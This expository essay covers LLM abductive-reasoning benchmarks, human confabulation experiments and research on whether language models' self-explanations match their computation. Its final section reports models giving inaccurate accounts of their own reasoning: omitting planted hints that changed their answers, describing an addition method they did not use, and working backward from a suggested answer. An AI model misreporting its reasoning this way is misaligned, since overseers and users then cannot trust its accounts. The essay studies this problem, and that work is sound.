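The two weaker models also did worse on abduction, with or without examples. "Neither" was the right answer to half the abduction problems, so a program that always answered "neither" would have beaten every abduction score except Llama's 75.5. Without examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" on those 108 problems. Given a reversed rule like the one about white things, it always picked the statement that followed by deduction, treating what the premises implied as an explanation of them.

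That is a real error, but the test uses an odd notion of explanation. It treats the bag that balls came from as the explanation for their being white, though being in a bag doesn't make them white. A model that had learned what people normally accept as an explanation might reasonably get this wrong, and Llama's score doubled once it had been shown what the task required. Abe and colleagues expected people to find abduction easier than deduction but did not test this on people. They also mention psychological research suggesting that people find deduction more natural for judging a probable cause.

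The same study tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. In 66 of the abduction problems the rule contradicted common sense (for instance, everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy), and in another 66 it agreed with common sense. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 31 of the believable problems and 23 of the unbelievable ones. With examples, Llama 3 70B solved 49 and 48, showing almost no bias, but with the same number of examples it solved 60 and 48 of the deduction problems. Outside such tests, a reasoner should be suspicious of a rule that conflicts with what she knows, but here the rule was given and the right answer didn't depend on whether it was believable.

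### Newer models and evidence in stages

*AbductionBench* tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash but no Claude model, on 50 problems from each of 27 datasets. Models now do much better on the long mysteries. The best model solved 73.3 per cent of its True Detective sample, compared with 42.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 in the survey and 47 per cent for the average human solver, though the samples and prompts differed. The best human solvers still do better, at over 80 per cent.

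Writing out a chain of thought helped where the answer required several logical steps, raising one small model's score on ProofWriter from 15.3 to 52.7 per cent, but it often hurt open-ended generation. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna's score on a task of proposing scientific mechanisms fell from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent. Within each dataset, accuracy was lower when chains were longer, though this may be because harder problems produce longer chains.

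Salimi and colleagues also had a language model rate the written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind the answer. Correct chains covered more of the observations and compared the candidates more thoroughly, while incorrect ones contained a wider variety of hypotheses. Listing more candidates, the obvious remedy for a bad lot, is evidently not enough unless the model then uses the evidence to narrow them down.

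In five of the datasets, the model had to ask questions or run checks before answering, as real investigators usually must, and scores were low. The best result on a simulated medical examination was 58 per cent. On finding a fault in a cloud computing system, the best model scored 10 per cent, and four of the eight models scored zero. The share of Gemini's actions that the judge considered relevant also fell, from 52 per cent at the first step to 25 per cent by the last one measured. Part of that decline may be because a model stops asking once it has the answer, so the later steps come only from the cases that took longer.

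In another test, the model had to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks. It received clues in four to six batches and named a suspect after each one. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, it named the same suspect every time. By the final batch, it had corrected a wrong first answer in only seven runs and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in two. Most of the unchanged answers were wrong, so the model's consistency did not reflect justified confidence.

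Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation. That may be right, but a model that knows little about the guilty group would also fail to name it, however many clues it received. The first problem calls for better revision and the second for better knowledge. A researcher could distinguish them by giving the model a list of suspects that includes the right one. Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or minimized it where they couldn't, so the results may understate what the models can normally do.

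### Scoring explanations by their virtues

All these tests compare the model's answer with one that somebody already has. A doctor or a scientist needs a way to judge explanations before anyone knows the answer. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, tried using some of the explanatory virtues for this. They gave models questions about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers, and had the model write an explanation in support of each answer, in "if–then" steps. They then computed:

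- Consistency: whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the premise using those steps.
- Depth: how many of the steps the derivation needs.
- Drift: how many nouns appear in the explanation but not in the question or the proposed answer.
- Coherence: how strongly, on average, the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, as rated by another model.
- Uncertainty: how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "might" and "probably".

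Depth and drift are meant to measure simplicity. Suppose a balloon grew, and the proposed cause is that a girl blew into it. The model writes that if someone blows into a balloon, air enters it, and that if air enters a balloon, it grows. The depth is 2 because the explanation has two steps, and the drift is 1 because "air" is the only new noun. A regression fitted to a small set of examples combines the measures into one score, and the method picks the explanation with the higher score.

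The combined score picked the right answer 77 per cent of the time on explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote for one of the two datasets. When GPT-3.5 itself was asked to judge which explanation was better, it was right 59 per cent of the time, and people were right 95 per cent of the time. Across three models and both datasets, the combined score was right between 70 and 77 per cent of the time.

Consistency alone scored 51 per cent, barely better than chance, because the models also wrote logically valid explanations for the wrong answers. Hedging was the best single measure, at 70 per cent, but it isn't an explanatory virtue and may only reflect how often the training text supports a claim. If so, it indicates what Lipton would call likeliness, not loveliness. Simplicity and coherence contributed something of their own, since the score without hedging was still 73 per cent. Because the regression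 was fitted to questions about everyday causes, the weight it gives simplicity might not suit medicine, where patients can have two diseases at once.

A successor called GEAR (He et al., 2025) rates whole sets of hypotheses. According to Salimi et al., it measures how consistent the hypotheses are, how well they generalize, and how diverse they are, without using a reference answer. It would therefore not penalize a good explanation for differing from the expected one. However, it works only for hypotheses that a computer can run as code, which excludes most of what people want explained, such as why someone is in a bad mood.

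### Is this abduction at all?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to abduce. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A model learns statistical patterns in text and writes by choosing probable continuations.
2. Its training text is full of explanations that people reached by abduction.
3. The model can therefore produce text with the form of an abduction, and often the right content, without weighing any hypotheses.
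4. It has no independent means of checking an explanation against the world.

Floridi and colleagues give the example of a car that won't start on a cold morning. A chatbot may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then add that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic might give the same answer after comparing the two. They argue that the chatbot picks a likely cause because explanations in its training text usually end by picking one. They also think this is why models offer an explanation when the right response would be "I don't know", a tendency they call "over-abduction".

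The alternative is to judge a reasoner by results. On this view, a system is doing abduction if it regularly finds the right hypothesis and prefers it to its rivals for a range of unfamiliar observations, whatever goes on inside it. *AbductionBench* is compatible with this view but doesn't argue for it. It defines generation and selection by what the model receives and produces, and states that the two are not stages of the model's internal computation.

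Floridi and colleagues' first step doesn't establish much on its own. They accept that a Bayesian network effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it computes the most probable cause of some symptoms, though it too does only arithmetic on probabilities. They would answer that its probabilities concern diseases, while a language model's concern words. But a language model might predict words by internally comparing diseases. Whether it does is an empirical question, and their paper reports no experiments.

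The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. Peirce left testing to a later stage of inquiry, and the woman in the kitchen checked nothing before she settled on the snack as the explanation. A reasoner that can't test its hypotheses has good reason to be cautious about them, but it may still have reached them by abduction. Floridi and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that models seem to generate hypotheses but not justify them.

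The third step is the strongest. Many test items resemble thousands of passages in the training text, and ART has been public since 2020, so a model may have seen the answers. Besides language models, *AbductionBench* tested Jev, a commercial system that outputs a choice with probabilities and writes no text. Jev scored 86.7 per cent on ART, about as well as many language models, but only 36 per cent on the long mysteries. So a high score on short items isn't good evidence that a model can put together an explanation from scattered clues. The best language model scored 73.3 per cent on those mysteries, which is more impressive unless the solutions were in its training text.

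### Evidence that would separate the two views

If models rely on familiar patterns, they should do worse as problems depart from them. Floridi and colleagues expect this, and say that a puzzle with an unfamiliar twist may defeat a model when a person would adapt. A researcher could test this by telling a model that on some planet rain dries whatever it touches and wind makes things wet, then asking what explains a wet lawn after a storm. A model that relies on ordinary word associations will say rain. The researcher should also ask what wind does on this planet, to check that a wrong answer isn't just a misreading. The unbelievable rules in Abe and colleagues' study come close to this test. GPT-4 did worse on them but did not fail completely, and Llama with examples was hardly affected.

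Tests in unfamiliar domains would provide similar evidence. Lombrozo invented alien diseases so that her participants couldn't use medical knowledge, and the same method would stop a model from using remembered case reports. AbductionRules already depends on stated rules, but it asks for only one short missing fact, so a near-perfect score shows only that models can handle a very constrained version of the problem.

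A third test adds a fact that should overturn the conclusion. In the kitchen example, a model that favours the snack explanation should switch to the burglar if told that someone forced the window overnight, but not if told that a housemate forced it last year after losing her keys. A model that merely associates forced windows with burglars would wrongly switch in the second case too. The cyberattack test doesn't include such a fact, since its later clues only add to the evidence for the same group.

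These results would not settle everything, because Floridi and colleagues could attribute any success to better imitation. They also expect models to become more convincing as they capture more of the patterns in human language. To make their view testable, they would need to specify in advance which problems imitation can't solve. They also hold that models lack beliefs and a grasp of meaning. If abduction requires both by definition, no test score could show that a model does it.

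The claim that a model weighs no hypotheses is easier to investigate, because researchers can search the model's activations for something that tracks the strength of each candidate before the answer appears. A model could continue a familiar story without such a representation. Researchers could then strengthen the representation of the burglar hypothesis and see whether the model both names the burglar and reinterprets the crumbs to fit. Salimi and colleagues list how models represent and compare rival hypotheses among the questions that are still largely unanswered.

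## How people explain their own behaviour

A person explaining why they took one job over another may have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing facts about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Knowledge gained this way is called introspection. If the person instead works out their motives as an observer would, they are engaging in self-interpretation. Psychologists call the result confabulation when self-interpretation produces a plausible reason that the person sincerely believes but that played no part in the choice.

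His words alone don't show which of these he is doing. Since the 1960s, psychologists have looked for situations where they know something about the cause of a person's choice that the person may not.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. (The researchers found the effect by accident. They had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

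In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

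People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

These failures don't show how often people are wrong in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations that would fool their subjects. But they admit they were bad at finding such situations, because their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

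### The argument from observers

Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five details: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how the details had affected those ratings. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a reader's ratings.

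The correlations below would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none:

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. On the other three ratings both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson's argument from results like these goes roughly as follows:

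1. People often misreport what influenced their judgments and choices.
2. Their reports closely match the guesses of observers who have only a brief description of the situation.
3. The observers can't see into the subjects' minds, so they must be relying on general theories about what makes people like, choose or believe things.
4. The best explanation of the match is that the subjects rely on the same theories.
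5. The match is just as close when the reports are correct.
6. So even a correct report is no evidence of introspection if observers could have equalled it.

On this view, someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may have asked herself why people generally enjoy parties. She might have used private information only to check quickly that the guests didn't include anyone she strongly disliked.

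The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a common source, since two people who read a clock correctly will agree without having learned the time from each other. Agreement on wrong answers is much stronger evidence, which is why teachers suspect copying when two pupils make the same mistakes. Most of the support for the inference therefore comes from the results for liking, where the groups agreed with each other and not with the facts.

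These results are also less reliable than they look. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a single detail could change it substantially. In 1978, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and their reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so the experiment could compare groups but couldn't establish that any particular reader was mistaken.

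### Patients with a divided brain

With some neurological patients, the experimenter knows what caused a particular act. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues tested patients after this operation by showing each half of the brain a different picture.

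*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts the best-known case, in which experimenters showed a picture of a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which went with the snow, with his left. When the experimenter asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Experimenters also showed written commands to the right hemisphere of a patient who could read with it. *A little history goes a long way* reports that when the command was "stand up", he explained his action by saying that he needed to stretch.

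The explanations available to the speaking hemisphere were a bad lot, since nothing it had received could have suggested snow. Yet the patient answered at once, apparently unaware that anything was missing, instead of saying "I don't know".

These cases show that a person can give a fluent, sincere explanation without any access to the cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so. Healthy people may have better access to their reasons, since the surgery removed the connection that would normally have carried the information about the snow.

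### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual healthy people explaining a choice they hadn't made. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the photograph of the other woman instead.

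The 120 participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent. They did no better when the two women looked less alike. The Psychologist reported that Johansson ruled out, on the basis of the interviews, that participants were just too polite to mention the swap. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports the same effect when people chose consumer goods by taste and smell, where they detected no more than a third of swaps.

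Some reasons fitted only the wrong photograph, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman now in front of him. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman now shown looked solemn. Many fitted either woman. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped and unswapped choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. The main difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, though in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

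*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) then looked for subtler differences with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. It compared 163 explanations given after undetected swaps with 228 ordinary ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and again found very few differences.

The similarity between the ordinary explanations and the confabulated ones doesn't show that the ordinary ones were confabulated too, though the 2005 paper raises this possibility and calls it a radical reading. An explanation can be true even if a made-up one sounds just like it. But the similarity does mean that a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell a true explanation from a made-up one, and apparently the speaker can't either.

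Some of the answers also have a more innocent interpretation. A participant holding a photograph may take "Why did you choose her?" to mean "What is attractive about this face?" and answer that question truthfully. She would still be wrong about which woman she had picked, but her report of what she now likes could be accurate.

### What people can be expected to know

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed this objection in 1980. Someone who thinks aloud while doing mental arithmetic can easily say that she is carrying the two, because she is already attending to that step. But when asked afterwards why she used one method and not another, she may have to infer the cause, since it isn't in her memory if she never attended to it. Ericsson and Simon therefore expected reports of current thoughts to be fairly trustworthy, and explanations of causes much less so.

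In the stockings experiment, for example, saying that position influenced a shopper means that she might have chosen differently if the pairs had been in another order. She can't discover that through introspection, however good it is. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't tell by watching her either, and found out only by counting many people's choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection.

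Nisbett and Wilson anticipated some of this. They accepted that people know their own sensations and what they are attending to, and that they know their emotions and plans better than observers do. They counted all of these as mental contents and denied only that people have access to the processes that produce them. They also conceded that their subjects might have been right to name something else as a more important cause, or might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They wrote that their studies couldn't show people would fail to identify these processes if interrupted in the middle of a decision or coached to pay attention to it.

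The boundary between content and process is hard to draw, though. The psychologist Peter White wrote in 1987 that nobody had managed to draw it, and that the original proposal was untestable because an accurate report needn't come from introspection. Even if these objections hold, the shoppers answered a question they had no means of answering, and most of them didn't realize it.

### Three accounts of self-knowledge

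Philosophers disagree about how people know their own beliefs, desires and decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) divides the theories into those in which the mind represents its own states directly and those in which it learns about them indirectly.

David Armstrong defended a direct theory in 1968, on which people have an inner sense that scans their mental states much as eyesight scans a room. Like eyesight, it could fail, so a person might be wrong about what she believes. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a more limited version in 2003. On their view, a monitoring mechanism takes a belief, such as that it is raining, and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". To work out why she believes or does something, a person instead uses the same reasoning she applies to other people. Their theory therefore predicts that people report their current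 mental states reliably but are often wrong about causes. It also predicts that an illness or injury could damage one ability and spare the other.

In a 2018 book, Alex Byrne argues that people learn what they believe by considering the world, not by using an inner scanner. To find out whether she believes that it will rain, a person considers whether it will rain. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the weather. If she concludes that it will rain, she believes it, so her report of that belief is true even if it doesn't rain. Mistakes about current beliefs should therefore be rare. But she only learns what she believes now this way, which may differ from what she believed last week. If people explain their choices in a similar way, the result should look a lot like choice blindness. They would consider the face in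 front of them, find something to like, and report it as their reason.

Peter Carruthers argued in 2011 that people know their own attitudes only by interpretation. He allows that they have direct access to what they see, hear and feel, including mental images and inner speech, but thinks they must infer their judgments and decisions from these experiences and from their own behaviour and circumstances. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe this general approach as turning on oneself the "theory of mind" that one uses to understand others. It predicts that people will make errors about their current attitudes, as well as about causes, whenever the evidence is misleading, and that these errors will resemble those of an observer with the same evidence.

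Carruthers would expect the plausible but wrong explanations in the experiments above, but they are also consistent with the view of Nichols and Stich, who agree that people infer the causes of their behaviour. The theories differ on whether people misjudge what they currently want, feel or believe, and the evidence on that is harder to interpret.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1967 experiment on people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat, which sped up before electric shocks but stayed steady for pictures of snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were fake did, but they didn't report being any less frightened. They may have been wrong about their current fear, or they may have been just as afraid and decided to approach anyway.

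*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect movement. This looks like self-interpretation, in which people use what they did as evidence of what they wanted. But the mistake also changed their later preferences, so a report that was wrong at first may have become true.

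### Choosing a home

The strongest evidence for introspection comes from a type of experiment Nisbett and Wilson recommended. They knew of studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, to some extent, how much weight they gave to different facts, but suspected that these experts were reciting what they had learned in training. They argued that a fair test would have to compare such reports with what people could say without introspection.

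*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's accounts of their choices with the choices themselves. Each participant chose between two hypothetical homes 100 times. The homes differed on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A computer model used these choices to estimate how much weight the person had given each attribute. For example, someone who keeps choosing the larger home despite its worse kitchen must care more about size. Participants also reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, a question they hadn't known was coming.

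For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine estimated ones. It averaged 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. The figures for homes were high partly because about half the participants had relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without those people, the averages in the three studies were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

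Observers then saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. Participants were also better than observers at identifying the method they had used, such as deciding on one attribute alone. Only 35 to 47 per cent of participants got it completely right, though guessing would have been right only about one time in six.

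This accuracy surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, and their mean guess was 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80.

Some private knowledge other than introspection might explain the advantage over observers. A woman who has always hated small homes could infer that size mattered to her without observing anything about how she chose. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging. Neither check is decisive, since a person can know her own tastes without much experience, and people of the same age and background often have different ones. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled such explanations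 out. They suggest altering how people choose in some way that would be hard to predict, then seeing whether they can report the change. (With language models, researchers can do this by training in randomly chosen weights.)

### Contents and causes

The weights that people reported in this experiment were causes of their choices, so people can't always be guessing at causes. But all nine attributes were in a table on the screen, and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone who thinks "too much traffic" and picks the other home has the cause in mind as she chooses, and can remember it afterwards. The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings.

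The evidence therefore best supports a distinction between people reporting what they are attending to or feeling now and explaining what caused their behaviour. They seem to be fairly good at the first, though the snake experiment is a reason for some caution. Their explanations of causes are most trustworthy when the cause was a thought or feeling they noticed at the time. Even then, they have to infer that it made a difference, since a person can think about traffic and choose for another reason.

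How much people notice about their own thinking may not be fixed. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people to attend to their thinking and then checking their reports against objective evidence. For example, people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but they usually don't report that familiarity affected them. If they began to report it after training, that would suggest they could have noticed the influence through introspection all along. This would only hold if they learned of it by attending to their own reactions, because anyone who had read about the effect could give the same answer.

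## Whether a model's stated reasons match what drove its answer

A language model learns from text full of people's explanations, so it can give a sensible reason for almost anything it does, even if that reason didn't come from the process that produced its answer. Sometimes the reason is still correct. Researchers can test this by introducing a cause themselves and seeing whether the model reports it, or by changing the question and seeing whether the stated reason still holds.

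### Plausible, faithful and grounded

A self-explanation can be plausible, meaning that a listener finds it convincing, without being faithful (matching what determined the behaviour) or grounded (caused by what it describes). The chatbot that ranked the job applicants might give any of these explanations:

| Stated reason | What decided the ranking | Source of the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
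| Experience | Order of the files | What recruiters usually say | Plausible only |
| Experience | Experience | What recruiters usually say | Plausible and faithful |
| Experience | Experience | The computation behind the ranking | Plausible, faithful and grounded |
| Order of the files | Order of the files | The computation behind the ranking | Faithful and grounded |

Suppose a chatbot ranks job applicants by experience and cites experience as its reason, but only because recruiters usually say that. Its explanation is true by luck, and studying that one ranking would not reveal the problem. If the order of the files determines the next ranking, the chatbot will still cite experience. A researcher can detect this kind of luck by changing what determines the ranking and checking whether the explanation changes too.

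A manager who is told that a chatbot favoured an applicant because their file came first might well think the explanation is a malfunction, even though it is the one she most needs to hear. Developers who train a model on users' ratings of its explanations reward plausibility directly, but reward faithfulness only as far as users can recognize it. An explanation grounded in what drove the answer can also be incomplete. For example, the chatbot might report that applicants' experience affected its choice but omit that their universities did too.

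### Replaying the rules

Some early expert systems were designed to give explanations that reflected how they reached their answers. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed one such system, MYCIN, at Stanford University in the 1970s. It used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, and kept a record of the rules it applied. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was working on. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it.

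These replies could hardly be unfaithful, but they weren't always informative. William Clancey pointed out in 1983 that MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children. The drug can stain developing teeth, but nobody had included that reason in the rules, so the program could display the rule without being able to explain it.

Michael Wick and William Thompson argued in 1992 that a record of rules suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They proposed "reconstructive" explanations, in which a separate process reorganizes the original reasoning and adds knowledge to make a clearer case for the conclusion. A doctor who recognizes measles at a glance does something similar when she justifies the diagnosis to a student symptom by symptom.

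A language model's explanation of its answer is more like a reconstruction of its reasoning than a replay. The model has no list of rules to read out, and it can compose the explanation from general knowledge of the subject and of how people justify such answers. The designers of a reconstructive system decide what an explanation may take from the original reasoning, but nobody decides this for a language model. A user can't tell how much of the original computation, if any, went into the explanation.

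### A further output

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that none does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model produces an output, and a user asks it to explain that output.
2. To produce the explanation, the model simply runs again and predicts more tokens.
3. A true account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, weights or activations involved in the first output.
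4. If the model can't access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them.
5. So the explanation is an output like any other, with no special authority about the first.

Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own outputs "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they claim to describe. He discusses the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had used a second output to check the first by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful, for example as arguments for and against an answer, as long as users know what they are.

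The fourth step depends on a doubtful condition. While a model writes its explanation, its layers still read activations from earlier tokens, including those that helped produce the first output, so the explanation can draw on stored traces of that output. But a layer can't read activations from the layers above it. Anything the model computed near the top of the network is therefore available only to the last few layers when it explains itself, which leaves few layers to turn that information into words.

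Models may not use these traces when they explain themselves. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered models' activations and found that a probe could usually detect the change, but eight models that were free to report it did no better than chance. One model learned to report such changes after fine-tuning. So Sarkar is right that a user can't assume a self-explanation is grounded just because the same model wrote the answer, but his argument doesn't prove that self-explanations must be ungrounded.

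### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a clear case of a model giving a plausible explanation that didn't match its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, used it to map which internal features influenced which, and tested parts of the map by intervening on the model itself.

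The model did not add the numbers as children learn to at school. It used parallel paths:

- One path worked with approximate sizes. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum somewhere in the nineties.
- Another path worked only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

Neither path could have found the answer alone, because the approximate path couldn't distinguish 94 from 95 and the last-digit path couldn't distinguish 95 from 15. But any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range with the right last digit is 95.

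When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This was partly right, since the model had combined the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the researchers found no carrying step. The model had probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, while its training rewarded correct sums regardless of how it reached them.

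The model, like the people who explained the swapped photographs, may have been answering a slightly different question. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a way to get 95, and the model correctly described one, which was carrying. That answer is better for a child learning arithmetic but worse for someone who wants to know what the model can do, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate and a last digit aren't enough to add two twelve-digit numbers.

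This case can't show how often models explain themselves wrongly. Tracing a computation takes experts a lot of work, and the result is still an inference about a complicated system. Most tests of faithfulness therefore examine only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they showed a model several worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then a new question. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models wrote detailed reasoning in support of their wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the planted influence, much as the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right did not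 mention position as a reason.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models in 2025, including some that write a long chain of thought before answering. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as "the answer is C", to find the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports rates below 20 per cent for the same study. The rates varied with the type of hint, which probably explains the difference.

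A hint can also shape the reasoning itself. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes a case in which researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem and told it the answer was 4. Claude settled on that number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it. A reader would see an ordinary calculation, with nothing to indicate that the answer came first.

Models in 2026 still often leave hints out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked the open model Qwen3.5-397B why it had given particular answers. Some were to exam questions with a planted hint, such as that a Stanford professor favoured (B). Others were verdicts on who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, where the user had volunteered an opinion. Claude Opus 4.8 then explained the same answers as an outside observer. These are the percentages of explanations that credited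 the hint or opinion:

| | When it changed the answer | When it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam questions | 38 | 3 |
| Qwen, disputes | 0 | 0 |
| Opus, exam questions | 91 | 36 |
| Opus, disputes | 100 | 100 |

Opus cited the user's opinion as a reason in every dispute, whether or not it had changed the verdict, so its explanations didn't show when the opinion mattered. A researcher who looked only at the cases where the opinion changed the verdict would still give Opus a perfect score. Developers could likewise get a model to pass a hint test by training it to report every hint as an influence, without making its explanations more informative.

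Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A hint may decide between two answers that the model already had reasons for, in which case the reasons it gives could also be real causes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a model may omit an influential hint because it has limited room to write its reasoning. Its account would then be incomplete, though not necessarily false. This is somewhat reassuring for a researcher studying the model, but it does little to help a user who needed to know about the hint.

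Mentioning the hint doesn't establish that an explanation is grounded either, since anyone can see the hint in the prompt. The tests will also become less useful if planted hints change models' answers less often, because there will be fewer cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem".

### Altering the written reasoning

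A chain of thought comes before the answer, so researchers can alter it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by removing steps, or by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer early. If the answer stayed the same, the model hadn't needed the missing text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a complementary test that inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether the model follows them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that a model may write a wrong step in a maths problem and still reach the right answer without mentioning the error, which means something other than the written steps produced the answer.

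*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys this work and reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its description of the method had no effect on the sum. A model that can solve a problem only by writing out twenty steps has to write steps that are at least somewhat useful to it. "Performative" reasoning is the other extreme, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

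Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may not describe how the model reached the answer. The model could be using the text mainly to store intermediate results, as someone might jot numbers in a margin. And if deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't prove the step misdescribed the model's reasoning, because the model may have carried out the same step internally.

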